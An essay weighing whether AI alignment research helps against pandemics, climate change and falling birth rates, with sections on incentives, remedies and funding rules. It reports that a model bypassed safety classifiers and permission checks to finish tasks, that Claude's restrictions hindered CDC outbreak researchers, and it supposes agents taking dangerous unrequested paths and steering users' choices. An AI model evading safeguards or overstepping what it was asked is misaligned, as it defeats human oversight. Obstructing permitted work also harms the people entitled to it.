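The same document describes a more encouraging exercise, in which five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But all the teams had the model, so the main evidence of how much it contributed is the participants' opinions. The exercise also ended at the planning stage.

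Narrower tools have produced clearer gains. Before 2020, determining one protein's structure took months or years and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million structures. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* mentions a University of Florida algorithm that can predict which coronavirus variant might spread fastest, which could help with surveillance. Neither example shows how much sooner anyone received a vaccine or a diagnosis.

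Alignment does not seem to have limited these tools. Each tool does one task, and scientists can check its predictions against laboratory measurements or the spread of variants. Design was also a quick part of making a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna and American government scientists settled on their vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, after large clinical trials. Alignment would matter more if researchers gave whole projects to general-purpose agents, whose work is harder to check.

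Progress on reliability also makes safeguards more necessary. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that biological weapons and vaccines rely on the same information. If wrong answers held back the novices in the trial, a more truthful model would have helped them, and would help a malicious user too.

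Safeguards can also obstruct medical work. Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have programmes that give vetted users wider access, which should reduce this conflict if the vetting is quick enough for an emergency.

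### Institutions that serve both purposes

The third route has produced funding and rules, but it is too early to know whether they have reduced the risk. In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will use AI to help discover medicines and vaccines, and will also try to stop people using AI to build biological weapons. New medicines and vaccines could save lives in a natural outbreak even if no one ever uses AI to build such a weapon.

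The two causes also share an institution in American policy on synthetic DNA. Commercial suppliers of custom DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked it and issued another order that would have covered more researchers, but the government missed its deadline for the new rules. In February 2026 there was still no general screening requirement, according to Transformer.

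In June, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, and by November the government had imposed new rules on ordering it. The letter may have helped, but two senators had already introduced a bipartisan screening bill in February. Either way, some AI executives used their influence to support a measure that would work just as well against an attacker who had never used AI.

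### Is this an alignment problem at all?

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness. But they object to AI safety campaigners recasting AI's effect on biological risk as a problem for methods such as alignment. They think AI amplifies existing weaknesses, and that governments should fix those weaknesses.

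In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan make the practical argument for measures that don't rely on controlling AI models. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen DNA orders and track access to dangerous materials, which helps whether or not AI was involved. Controls on models depend on a single barrier, and Kapoor and Narayanan think openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Several biosecurity specialists have similar priorities. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of useful measures have nothing to do with AI.

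One reply is that no single defence is reliable, so it makes sense to have several. A company can restrict its own model in weeks, whereas the American rules on DNA orders took years. Even a delay of a few months could be useful if governments used it to strengthen the other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say testing models before release could give defenders more time. But this is an argument for safeguards and has little to do with alignment.

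A better argument for the contribution of alignment work concerns AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that an agent with a legitimate research goal might take a dangerous path that nobody requested. A filter designed to detect malicious users could miss this, because the user would not be malicious. The article acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project or making a dangerous pathogen by itself.

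Alignment also affects whether safeguards work. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. They were not attempts to make weapons, but they are relevant here because a filter is less useful if the model tries to bypass it.

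This gives alignment work a role in preventing pandemics, and that role grows as agents become more independent. It does not overturn Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities, because an agent would also need physical materials. A supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether a person or an agent placed it.

### What alignment cannot supply

A "yes" in the table means that the defence could help with that kind of outbreak, though not in every case. Screening does not stop an attacker who already has a pathogen, and clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch.

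| Defence | Natural outbreak | Attack without AI | Attack with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and access limits on AI models | no | no | yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | no | yes | yes |
| Clean indoor air and protective equipment | yes | yes | yes |
| Disease surveillance | yes | yes | yes |
| Stockpiles and vaccine factories | yes | yes | yes |

The defences in the last three rows work against every kind of outbreak and depend mainly on equipment, buildings and trained staff. *An AI4Chemist’s Perspective on Biosecurity*, another LessWrong post, gives an example of the practical problems: it is easier to design protective equipment for women and adapt it for men than the reverse. An AI system might suggest a better mask or air filter, but somebody still has to manufacture, pay for and install it before the outbreak.

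Governments often neglect pandemic preparation, partly because voters reward relief more. According to Transformer, the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, which reduced the country's capacity to trace diseases and distribute vaccines. Even if a perfectly aligned model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, patients would still need workers like these to distribute it.

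## Climate change, population decline and the claim that aligned AI would solve them

Some people in AI safety accept that their research does little for the climate or public health today but think it should still come first. They argue that a highly capable AI that did what people intended could solve most other problems, so anyone who cares about those problems should work on alignment. If they are right, money spent on solar panels or malaria nets goes to problems that AI will soon solve anyway.

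The argument needs four premises:

1. Such an AI arrives before the damage is done.
2. The main obstacle to solving the other problems is a lack of knowledge, not a lack of will.
3. Extra alignment work raises the odds that the AI does what people intend.
4. Waiting for it costs little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned AI would save 10 million people who would otherwise die, and that a grant for alignment research raises the chance of getting such an AI by 0.1 percentage points. The grant then saves 10,000 lives on average. But if the AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and governments have a 50% chance of acting on its advice, the average falls to 2,500. A grant of the same size for malaria nets that saved 3,000 people would do more good.

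The fourth premise fails for malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Even someone certain that AI would eradicate it in five years should expect about three million deaths before then, and bed nets could prevent some of them.

People who make this argument often add that misaligned AI could kill everyone. That may be a good reason to fund alignment research, but it is a separate one, because it would hold even if an aligned AI did nothing for the climate.

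### What "aligned" would have to mean

Companies mostly train their models to do tasks, such as writing emails or fixing code, the way users prefer. A model aligned in this sense would help an engineer design a wind farm and a geologist find more oil.

Some researchers want AI that acts on human values in general, or on the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nate Soares has argued that a superintelligence aligned with such ideal values would bring about something close to utopia. But nobody knows how to build one, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to build models that do what customers ask. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, prefers to use "alignment" only for systems that try to do what their designers intend. She points out that misuse, inequality and threats to global stability would remain even if researchers achieved this kind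 of alignment perfectly.

People could ask an aligned AI to work on climate change and population decline too, but whoever controlled the AI would have to want that, and other people would have to act on its answer, which they might not do. Factory farming, for example, continues even though many moral philosophers have argued for decades that it is wrong.

A better reply is that an invention can make willpower less necessary. If an AI invented a meat substitute that was cheaper and tastier than beef, farmers would raise fewer cattle even if no one's morals had improved. How well this reply works depends on the problem.

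### AI's emissions and the emissions it might prevent

Researchers have estimated both the climate damage AI does and the climate damage it might prevent. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA reported that use rose by 17% in 2025, to about 485 TWh, and projected that it would double by 2030. The power needed for each AI task is falling quickly, but more people are using AI, and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading.

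These figures cover all data centre work, and AI is only part of it. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that generating this electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. That share could reach 1% by 2030, or 1.4% if AI spreads very quickly.

The possible emissions cuts are larger. The IEA estimates that widespread use of existing AI tools in factories, vehicles and buildings would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. For example, software that controls heating and ventilation can cut a building's energy use by around 10%.

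Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in only three sectors: power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. They scored low-carbon products for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, judged how much AI could improve each score, and used past adoption of similar technologies to estimate how many more people would switch. They also estimated how much AI could improve the efficiency of power grids and shared cars.

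| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible savings in 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes |
| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | about 0.35–0.5 billion tonnes | an increase of 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes |
| Source of the savings | AI tools that already exist | wider use of AI, including discoveries it might make |
| Sectors | industry, transport and buildings | power, meat and dairy, light road vehicles |

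In both estimates, the possible emissions reductions exceed data-centre emissions even in the worst case. But data-centre emissions are already happening, while most of the reductions depend on people adopting the tools, and the IEA warns that there is currently "no momentum" that would ensure this. By the IEA's figures, adoption would have to reach about a quarter of the full potential to offset data-centre emissions, or about 36% if AI spreads very fast.

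Stern and colleagues' range depends heavily on meat and dairy, which provide between 0.9 and 3.0 billion tonnes of the savings. At the low end, AI helps raise the market share of alternative proteins from 8–14% to 18–33%. At the high end, the share reaches 27–50% because AI makes every kind of substitute as cheap as the original. Without this sector, the total would be about 2.3 billion tonnes. These shares are hard to predict because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet and on how many people would give up beef as a result.

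Neither estimate subtracts the emissions that AI might add elsewhere. If driverless cars drew people away from trains, for example, the extra driving could cancel some of the savings. Stern and colleagues leave out these rebound effects, as well as AI's use in high-emission industries, such as the oil company's search for new fields.

IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia conclude that fears of AI supercharging climate change "appear overstated", and so do hopes that AI alone will solve it. They estimate that wide use of today's AI tools could cut emissions by around 5% in 2035, much less than the world needs to meet its climate goals. In 2026 the IEA estimated that AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is about 3,600 TWh, more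 than seven times what data centres used in 2025.

### How much of this depends on alignment

Very little of AI's climate work depends on alignment research. Like AlphaFold, a program that forecasts wind or detects methane leaks does a single job that people can check. The IEA lists poor access to data, missing digital infrastructure and skills, regulatory and security restrictions, and social resistance as barriers to using AI. Alignment research would remove few of these, though a more trustworthy system might face less resistance.

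As in medicine, alignment would matter more if companies relied on general-purpose agents. An agent that balanced a power grid in a way its operators had not intended could cause a blackout. AI that was honest about its uncertainty would also help in the search for new materials. Stern and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind system that identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells, but someone still has to make the materials and test them.

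One route they suggest, using AI to nudge people towards alternative proteins, could even conflict with alignment. If a user asks for a beef recipe and the assistant steers them towards lentils, emissions may fall, but the assistant is no longer simply doing what the user intended.

The second premise, that knowledge is the main obstacle, is partly true of climate change. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. That share may since have fallen, but even a third would leave plenty of research for AI to do.

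Solar and wind power are already so cheap and attractive that Stern and colleagues expect AI to make little difference to how fast people adopt them. Yet Africa, with about 60% of the world's best solar resources, received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Investors see African projects as risky, partly because they have little information about how earlier projects turned out. AI might help by pooling such data, but Stern and colleagues still think governments need to direct investment, because markets alone may not deliver enough change. People who emit carbon also do not pay for most of the damage, and no discovery would fix that incentive problem by itself.

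Waiting also adds to warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. The world emits about 35 billion tonnes a year from burning fuel. Another ten years at that rate, while waiting for an AI to solve the problem, would add 350 billion tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so the delay would add about 0.16°C. An AI that ended all emissions on its first day would not undo that warming. To do that, it would also have to find a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and somebody would have to pay for the removal.

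### A shrinking population and the supply of ideas

Population decline is a more favourable test for the argument, because it is slow and one of its feared effects is a shortage of knowledge. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) examined how living standards would change if the world's population kept falling. His model starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A larger population discovers more ideas, and everyone gets richer by using them.

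In the simplest version, A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people:

growth rate of A = αN

N = N₀e^(−ηt)

The first line means that twice as many people make knowledge grow twice as fast, with α measuring how productive they are. In the second, the population starts at N₀ and shrinks at the rate η. As people disappear, the growth of knowledge slows in proportion. Adding up all future growth gives a limit:

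final knowledge ÷ knowledge today = e^(g/η)

Here g is today's growth rate of ideas. If ideas grow at 2% a year and the population shrinks at 1%, the limit is e², or about 7.4 times today's knowledge.

| Years from now | Population | Yearly growth of knowledge | Knowledge (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| 69 | 50% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 139 | 25% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 208 | 12.5% | 0.25% | 5.8 |
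| limit | towards 0 | towards 0 | 7.4 |

A population that stayed the same size would reach 7.4 in 100 years and keep rising. The shrinking population approaches that level but never reaches it. Its members are much richer than people today, but each generation is smaller than the one before and gains less. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

The limit is lower if ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, which some evidence suggests they do. Jones gives two sets of values for how fast this happens. Using them with the same 2% and 1%, knowledge would stop growing at about 1.9 or 2.5 times today's level instead of 7.4. If people forgot ideas faster than they found new ones, living standards would eventually fall.

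Jones also modeled people choosing how many children to have, and asked what policy would be best for each generation. If society adopts the best policy early enough, population and living standards can both grow without limit. But if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that one more person adds relatively little, which weakens the case for more births. In this model, the premise that waiting does little harm would be badly wrong unless AI changed the supply of ideas.

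### If AI does the research

Jones mentions in one sentence that AI might allow growth to continue as the population falls. That depends on whether AI helps human researchers or replaces them.

Suppose first that AI only makes people more productive. If it doubles their productivity, α, knowledge grows at 4% a year instead of 2%, and its limit rises from e² to e⁴ (about 55) times today's level. Growth still ends, because every idea still needs a person. In the version where ideas get harder to find, with the first of Jones's two sets of values, doubling productivity raises the limit only from 1.9 to about 2.4 times today's level.

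Now suppose that AI systems can do research alone, and let M be the number of people who would find as many ideas as they do. The growth rate becomes α(N + M). If M stays at a quarter of today's population, growth falls towards 0.5% a year but never below it, and knowledge has no limit. If ideas get harder to find, a fixed M would still remove the limit, but growth would keep slowing. With the same values as before, M would have to double every decade to sustain growth of about 2.3% a year. That would mean building more computers or making them more efficient, neither of which requires more births.

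Alignment has a clearer role in responding to population decline than in climate policy. An AI system doing research adds to M only if its results are correct, and each decade there would be fewer people to check them. But in fields where experiments or computer-checked proofs expose errors with little effort, much of the benefit would come from capability rather than alignment.

Even an AI that did research perfectly would solve only part of the problem, because it would keep knowledge growing but wouldn't stop the population from dwindling. Whether this counts as a solution depends on why a falling population is bad.

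### The case for concern

*After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, argues that population decline is bad because material progress may depend on a large population and because a disaster could more easily wipe out a small one. The book also argues that future lives have value for the people who live them, whatever those people do for anyone else. AI could help with material progress by replacing the ideas of people who are never born, and it could perhaps help protect a small population from disasters, but it could not replace the lives those people would have lived.

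Spears and Geruso estimate that about 120 billion people have been born so far. If the whole world settled at the current US birth rate, fewer than 30 billion more would ever be born, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to about 20 million by 2350. They see no automatic force that would bring birth rates back up to replacement level, roughly two children per woman.

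Spears and Geruso do not claim to have a policy that would produce a large and lasting change in birth rates, which governments have rarely managed. They call for research instead, and compare the field to climate science fifty years ago. Population decline fits the second premise better than cheap solar power does, because a lack of knowledge is one of the obstacles. An AI might discover what would make raising children easier. But many people have small families because they want them, and an AI that did what people intended would not try to change that.

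### Countries where birth rates have already fallen

Birth rates have been falling for decades, so economists can check whether the decline has hurt economies. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) found that countries with lower birth rates in 1950 grew faster between 1970 and 2020, after the babies born in 1950 had reached working age. One fewer birth per 100 people each year was associated with 26.8% higher output per working-age adult. The paper also found a smaller effect of the same kind on wages across different parts of the United States.

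NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) finds that countries with lower birth rates got more output from the same labour and capital, a productivity gain of 15 log points, or about 16%, over 30 years. It attributes this to companies adopting labour-saving machines and software when young workers are scarce. Consistent with that explanation, these countries also exported more high-tech goods and produced a larger share of patents in information technology. If this explanation is right, ageing countries will have a strong incentive to adopt AI quickly.

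Some of the evidence is less solid than the headline figure. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on countries' total output, but their estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 30%. In one appendix test using the logarithm of the birth rate, the link with output per working-age adult disappears once they control for education, urbanisation and continent together.

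The results also do not refute Jones. In his model, ideas spread across borders, so a country with few births can use discoveries made elsewhere. South Korea could have had one of the world's lowest birth rates and still benefited from medicines and microchips invented abroad. Comparing countries can show which ones did better with a shared stock of ideas, but it cannot show whether that stock would have grown faster if the world had more people. The world's population was also growing throughout the period.

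Another part of the study fits Jones's worry. To separate the effect of fewer people from the effect of fewer young people, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at Second World War deaths in 31 countries. Losing 1% of the pre-war population to military deaths, which were mostly of young men, was associated with about 9% higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths, which affected all ages, were associated with about 4% lower income per person, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that a scarcity of young workers raises output and that a smaller population does not.

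That distinction could matter a great deal later. If birth rates stay low for a century, the mix of ages eventually stabilizes, but the population keeps shrinking. Young workers would then stop becoming scarcer relative to older ones, while the number of people who could find new ideas would keep falling. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their findings "describe the past" and that China, for one, will soon age faster than any country in their data.

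### Whether AI arrives first

The blogger Scott Alexander, who defended the extinction warnings against Steven Pinker, thinks AI makes concerns about population decline moot. *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* argues that the effects of depopulation will take a century or more, and that AI or genetic engineering will almost certainly transform the world before then. Alexander gives a 5–10% chance that neither does.

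Alexander relied on older projections in which the world's population grows until after 2100. The United Nations now expects it to start falling before then, but the decline would still be slow compared with the timelines in most forecasts of advanced AI. Alexander also finds it odd to worry about a labour shortage and about machines taking everyone's jobs at the same time. He thinks that without more researchers, science would slow about tenfold in a century anyway, because the easier discoveries come first. A 30% fall in population would then reduce innovation in 2100 from 10% of today's level to 7%, which he finds hard to worry about.

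His argument supports the first premise, that AI will arrive in time, but not the claim that AI will solve the problem. In one of the futures he has in mind, AI kills everyone, which would make depopulation irrelevant without solving it. Someone who accepts his timing has a reason to care less about birth rates, but needs another argument to show that alignment research is the best use of the money.

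The economist Scott Sumner is less confident. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he describes advanced AI as a point beyond which nobody can forecast social trends. He leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible soon, but believes robots with human-level intelligence would be enough to automate almost all jobs. People might then have even fewer children because they would have so many other ways to enjoy themselves, or they might make large families the centre of their lives.

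On public debt, Sumner thinks governments should not budget as if they were going to win a lottery, even if many AI experts think the odds of winning are close to 100%. The same caution applies to birth rates. Research on why people have fewer children than they want costs little compared with data centres, and would be useful if AI progress slowed. It would also give a future AI better data.

### Whether AI affects birth rates

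AI might also speed up or slow the decline, but it cannot have caused most of it. The world's birth rate fell by more than half between 1950 and 2025, from 3.78 to 1.71 births per 100 people, and chatbots became popular only near the end of that period.

Arguments about AI's future effect on birth rates rely mainly on comparisons with older technologies. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, predicts that AI will probably lower them. He cites research that linked television's arrival to smaller families, including in Brazil, where soap operas showed viewers a different way to live. He also notes that birth rates have fallen sharply in many places since the iPhone appeared in 2007. The timing alone cannot show that phones were responsible, because the financial crisis began at about the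 same time.

Hess suggests two ways that AI could have a similar effect. It might take entry-level jobs from young adults, especially men, who tend to have more children if they earn more, and companion chatbots might replace some dating. Household robots could have the opposite effect by making parenthood less tiring, but he points out that no robot can yet replace a babysitter. He doesn't measure AI's own effect. A researcher could do so by comparing birth rates in places where AI reduced young people's earnings by different amounts, though a change in dating would take years to affect the number of births.

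Alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent the effect Hess fears from companion chatbots. A lonely user may want a patient companion available at any hour, and a chatbot that provided exactly that could still make the user less likely to look for a partner.

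## The shared failure of incentives and how to divide effort

Governments that let vaccine stocks run down, companies that burn coal and developers that release a model before testing it may all be responding to the same kind of incentive. They would have to pay to prevent the harm, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

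Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. Making the model safe would cost $1 billion, so each dollar spent would prevent $10 of expected damage. But the company is worth only $50 billion, so it could not lose more than that even if a court held it responsible for everything. Its expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is 5% of the expected damage. If it cares only about profit, it will not spend $1 billion to avoid losing $500 million.

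The company would still take some precautions. If $100 million of testing removed 40% of the danger, it would save the company $200 million and society $4 billion, so both would benefit. The other $900 million of precautions would save society $6 billion but the company only $300 million, so the company would have no financial reason to take them. Doing some safety work is therefore no evidence that a company does enough.

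### What voters reward

Governments could correct such failures, but politicians respond to incentives too. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

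Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1% increase in spending, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 less damage for each dollar spent, and Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 when they included later years. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and governments presumably build the most urgent flood defences first, so the next project would prevent less damage per dollar than earlier ones.

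Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris. Short memory, which the word "myopic" suggests, does not explain the results well. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects even when one administration both started and finished them. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward, say, a grant to strengthen their own roof.

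Gasper and Reeves (2011) judge voters more favorably. They found that voters in elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to how officials had acted. The two studies are compatible because voters can judge the response to a hurricane carefully without knowing that nobody had built a flood wall.

### Advice on pandemics since 2021

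After COVID-19, voters and politicians had good reason to know how much harm a pandemic can do. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, presented a plan to make COVID-19 the last pandemic of its kind. Global Issues' *Current system will not protect us from the next pandemic* (2021) reports that the panel wanted at least $10 billion in new financing.

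In November 2022, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, the Pandemic Fund began raising money for prevention in low- and middle-income countries. Two years later it had pledges of $982 million toward a target of at least $2 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. According to a Pandemic Fund factsheet (2026), 28 contributors have pledged nearly $3 billion so far. Demand for the fund's grants was more than six times the money available.

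In *No Time to Gamble* (June 2024), Clark and Johnson Sirleaf called their pandemic plan "a package only partly opened" and blamed a lack of political leadership and a divided international system. A separate G20 panel on financing met again four years after its first report and found the world still dangerously underprepared (National Academy of Medicine, *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action*). In May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak, a monitoring board reported that investment had not kept pace with the growing risk (Tomori, 2026, *Why Africa—and the World—Remain Dangerously Unprepared for the Next Pandemic*).

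A panel on pandemics will nearly always ask for more pandemic funding, so the gap between requests and pledges does not prove that the world spends too little. The Pandemic Fund also counts $10.1 billion that recipient countries and international partners have put up alongside its grants, though they might have spent some of that anyway. Still, the record fits the incentives. A government that pays for a laboratory abroad bears the whole cost but shares the protection with every other country, and if the laboratory stops an outbreak, voters at home may never hear of it.

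### Where the problems differ

The same description fits several of the problems in this dispute, but they differ in ways that affect what could be done about them.

| Problem | Who would have to act | How visible the damage is | Whether people can undo it | Whether the same actors get another chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | nearly every government | obvious in an outbreak, but successful prevention is invisible | not the deaths | yes, outbreaks recur |
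| Emissions | nearly every government, company and household | gradual and hard to trace to one source | only slowly and at great cost | yes, though the damage accumulates |
| Current AI harms | thousands of developers and organisations that use AI | obvious for a deepfake, often hidden for a biased decision | often in part | yes, daily |
| Frontier AI (the most capable models) | a few companies and governments | warning incidents are visible, the worst outcome only when it happens | not extinction or a permanent loss of control | not after the worst outcome |
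| Falling birth rates | hundreds of millions of couples | slow, and people dispute whether it is damage | over generations, if at all | yes, in each generation |

Emissions are the standard example of an externality. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 2% of it, preventing that tonne would save the country $4. Spending $50 to prevent it would not be worthwhile for that country alone, although the world would gain four times the cost.

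With hiring software, the employer chooses the product and the rejected applicant bears the loss. The applicant cannot see how the software treated other applicants, so the employer may never hear a complaint. Sycophancy fits the pattern less well, because the person harmed is often the customer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred the flattering answers. If a company gives users the flattery they like and it makes them worse at settling quarrels, the harm falls on the users as well as their friends and families.

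The incentive problem can remain for frontier AI even though executives would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. Each executive's life is one of about eight billion, while the company would receive a large share of the profit. An executive may also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, so stopping would give up the profit and remove little of the danger.

This race is less of a problem if the companies expect to deal with one another for years. Suppose that two companies each earn $3 billion a year if both test their models carefully, and $1 billion each if both skip the tests and customers lose trust. If only one skips them, it earns $5 billion that year and the other earns nothing. The company that skips them thus earns $2 billion more that year than if both had tested. But if its rival responds by skipping them from then on, it earns $2 billion less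 in every later year. Careful testing therefore pays if the company values each year's profit at least half as much as the profit of the year before. If it thinks that the first to build a very powerful system will win the whole market, or that a disaster will end the competition, it has little future profit to lose, so it has more reason to skip the tests now.

However, the small number of companies is an advantage, because they can watch one another and negotiate, which hundreds of millions of households cannot do about their emissions.

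### Why births are the most disputed case

Parents pay most of the cost of raising a child, but other people get some of the benefits, such as taxes and new ideas. In Jones's model of population decline, each idea can make everyone richer, so couples who consider only their own families have fewer children than would be best for society.

But a child also uses public services and adds to emissions. If a child brings other people $200,000 of benefits over a lifetime, couples have too few children if the costs to others are $150,000 and too many if they are $250,000. The comparison of countries by Acemoglu and colleagues makes it less likely that the economic loss so far has been large, but it doesn't measure the benefit of shared ideas.

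There is also a philosophical disagreement about whether people who are never born count. Spears and Geruso give weight to the good lives such people would have had. Another common view is that someone who never exists has lost nothing, so a couple does not harm anyone by not having children. The usual remedy for a harmful externality is to charge the people who cause it. For births, that would mean penalising people for having small families, which many would reject even if they thought the externality was real.

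### Remedies that might serve several problems

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. It works well for biased hiring software if applicants can find out how the software treated them, because the maker can usually afford the damages. It works less well for emissions, because millions of emitters contribute to any one flood. For a catastrophe caused by AI, liability is limited because, as in the opening example, a company worth $50 billion has no financial reason to care about losses beyond that amount. After an extinction, there would also be no courts to award damages. Judges could partly make up for these limits by imposing large penalties for near misses, such as when a model breaks into a computer system but does little damage.

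Compulsory insurance could in theory remove the limit. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion, and spending $1 billion to make the model safe would save it money. But no single insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim, and nobody has the accident records to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Insurance is more practical for fraud or faulty medical advice, where claims would be common enough for insurers to set a price.

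Independent audits could cover more of these problems. One auditor could test a model for both current harms and dangerous capabilities, and other auditors already check companies' emissions reports. But an audit only supplies information, so the company's incentives stay the same unless a regulator, an insurer or a customer acts on the result. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient.

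Treaties matter most for emissions, pandemics and frontier AI, where each country's restraint largely benefits others. But each problem would need its own treaty, because an emissions agreement has to count tonnes of carbon dioxide and an AI agreement might have to monitor computer chips. Treaties are also slow. The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) was still urging negotiators to complete the Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries would then have to ratify the agreement itself.

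None of these four remedies would do much about birth rates. Only audits could be used, without major changes, on both a biased hiring tool and a model that could help make a weapon. The shared incentive problem is a good reason to build capable auditors, but it gives us little reason to expect one reform to solve everything.

### From a shared cause to priorities

Some critics of the extinction warnings draw conclusions about priorities directly from a shared cause. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument, AI could threaten humanity only because of some human failing, such as carelessness. The critics conclude that because people already have other reasons to correct such failings, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

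Swoboda and colleagues consider the last step open to debate, and it does not follow from the others. Fires need oxygen, but fire brigades do not try to remove it from the air. Making a whole industry more careful might take decades, while a technical method for controlling a model might be ready sooner.

People who want alignment to come first can make a similar mistake in reverse. If incentives are at fault, better alignment methods may not be enough, because a company can decline to use a method that is expensive or makes its product less popular. Alignment research also wouldn't change voters' rewards or polluters' costs. The case for putting it first has to rest on whether the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere.

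Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) states the usual rule for making that comparison. Each additional dollar should do roughly the same amount of good in every area a funder supports. If one area has a higher return, the funder should move money there until the returns are equal.

Under the rule, a funder should rarely give everything to the most important cause, because returns usually fall as funding grows. Suppose that x million dollars does 3 ln(x) units of good in cause A and ln(x) in cause B. The next million then does about 3/x units in A and 1/x in B, so at equal funding it does three times as much good in A. But the best split of $900 million is $675 million for A and $225 million for B, because the next million then does the same good in both. If other donors had already given A $800 million and B $100 million, the next million would do about 2.7 times as much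 good in B.

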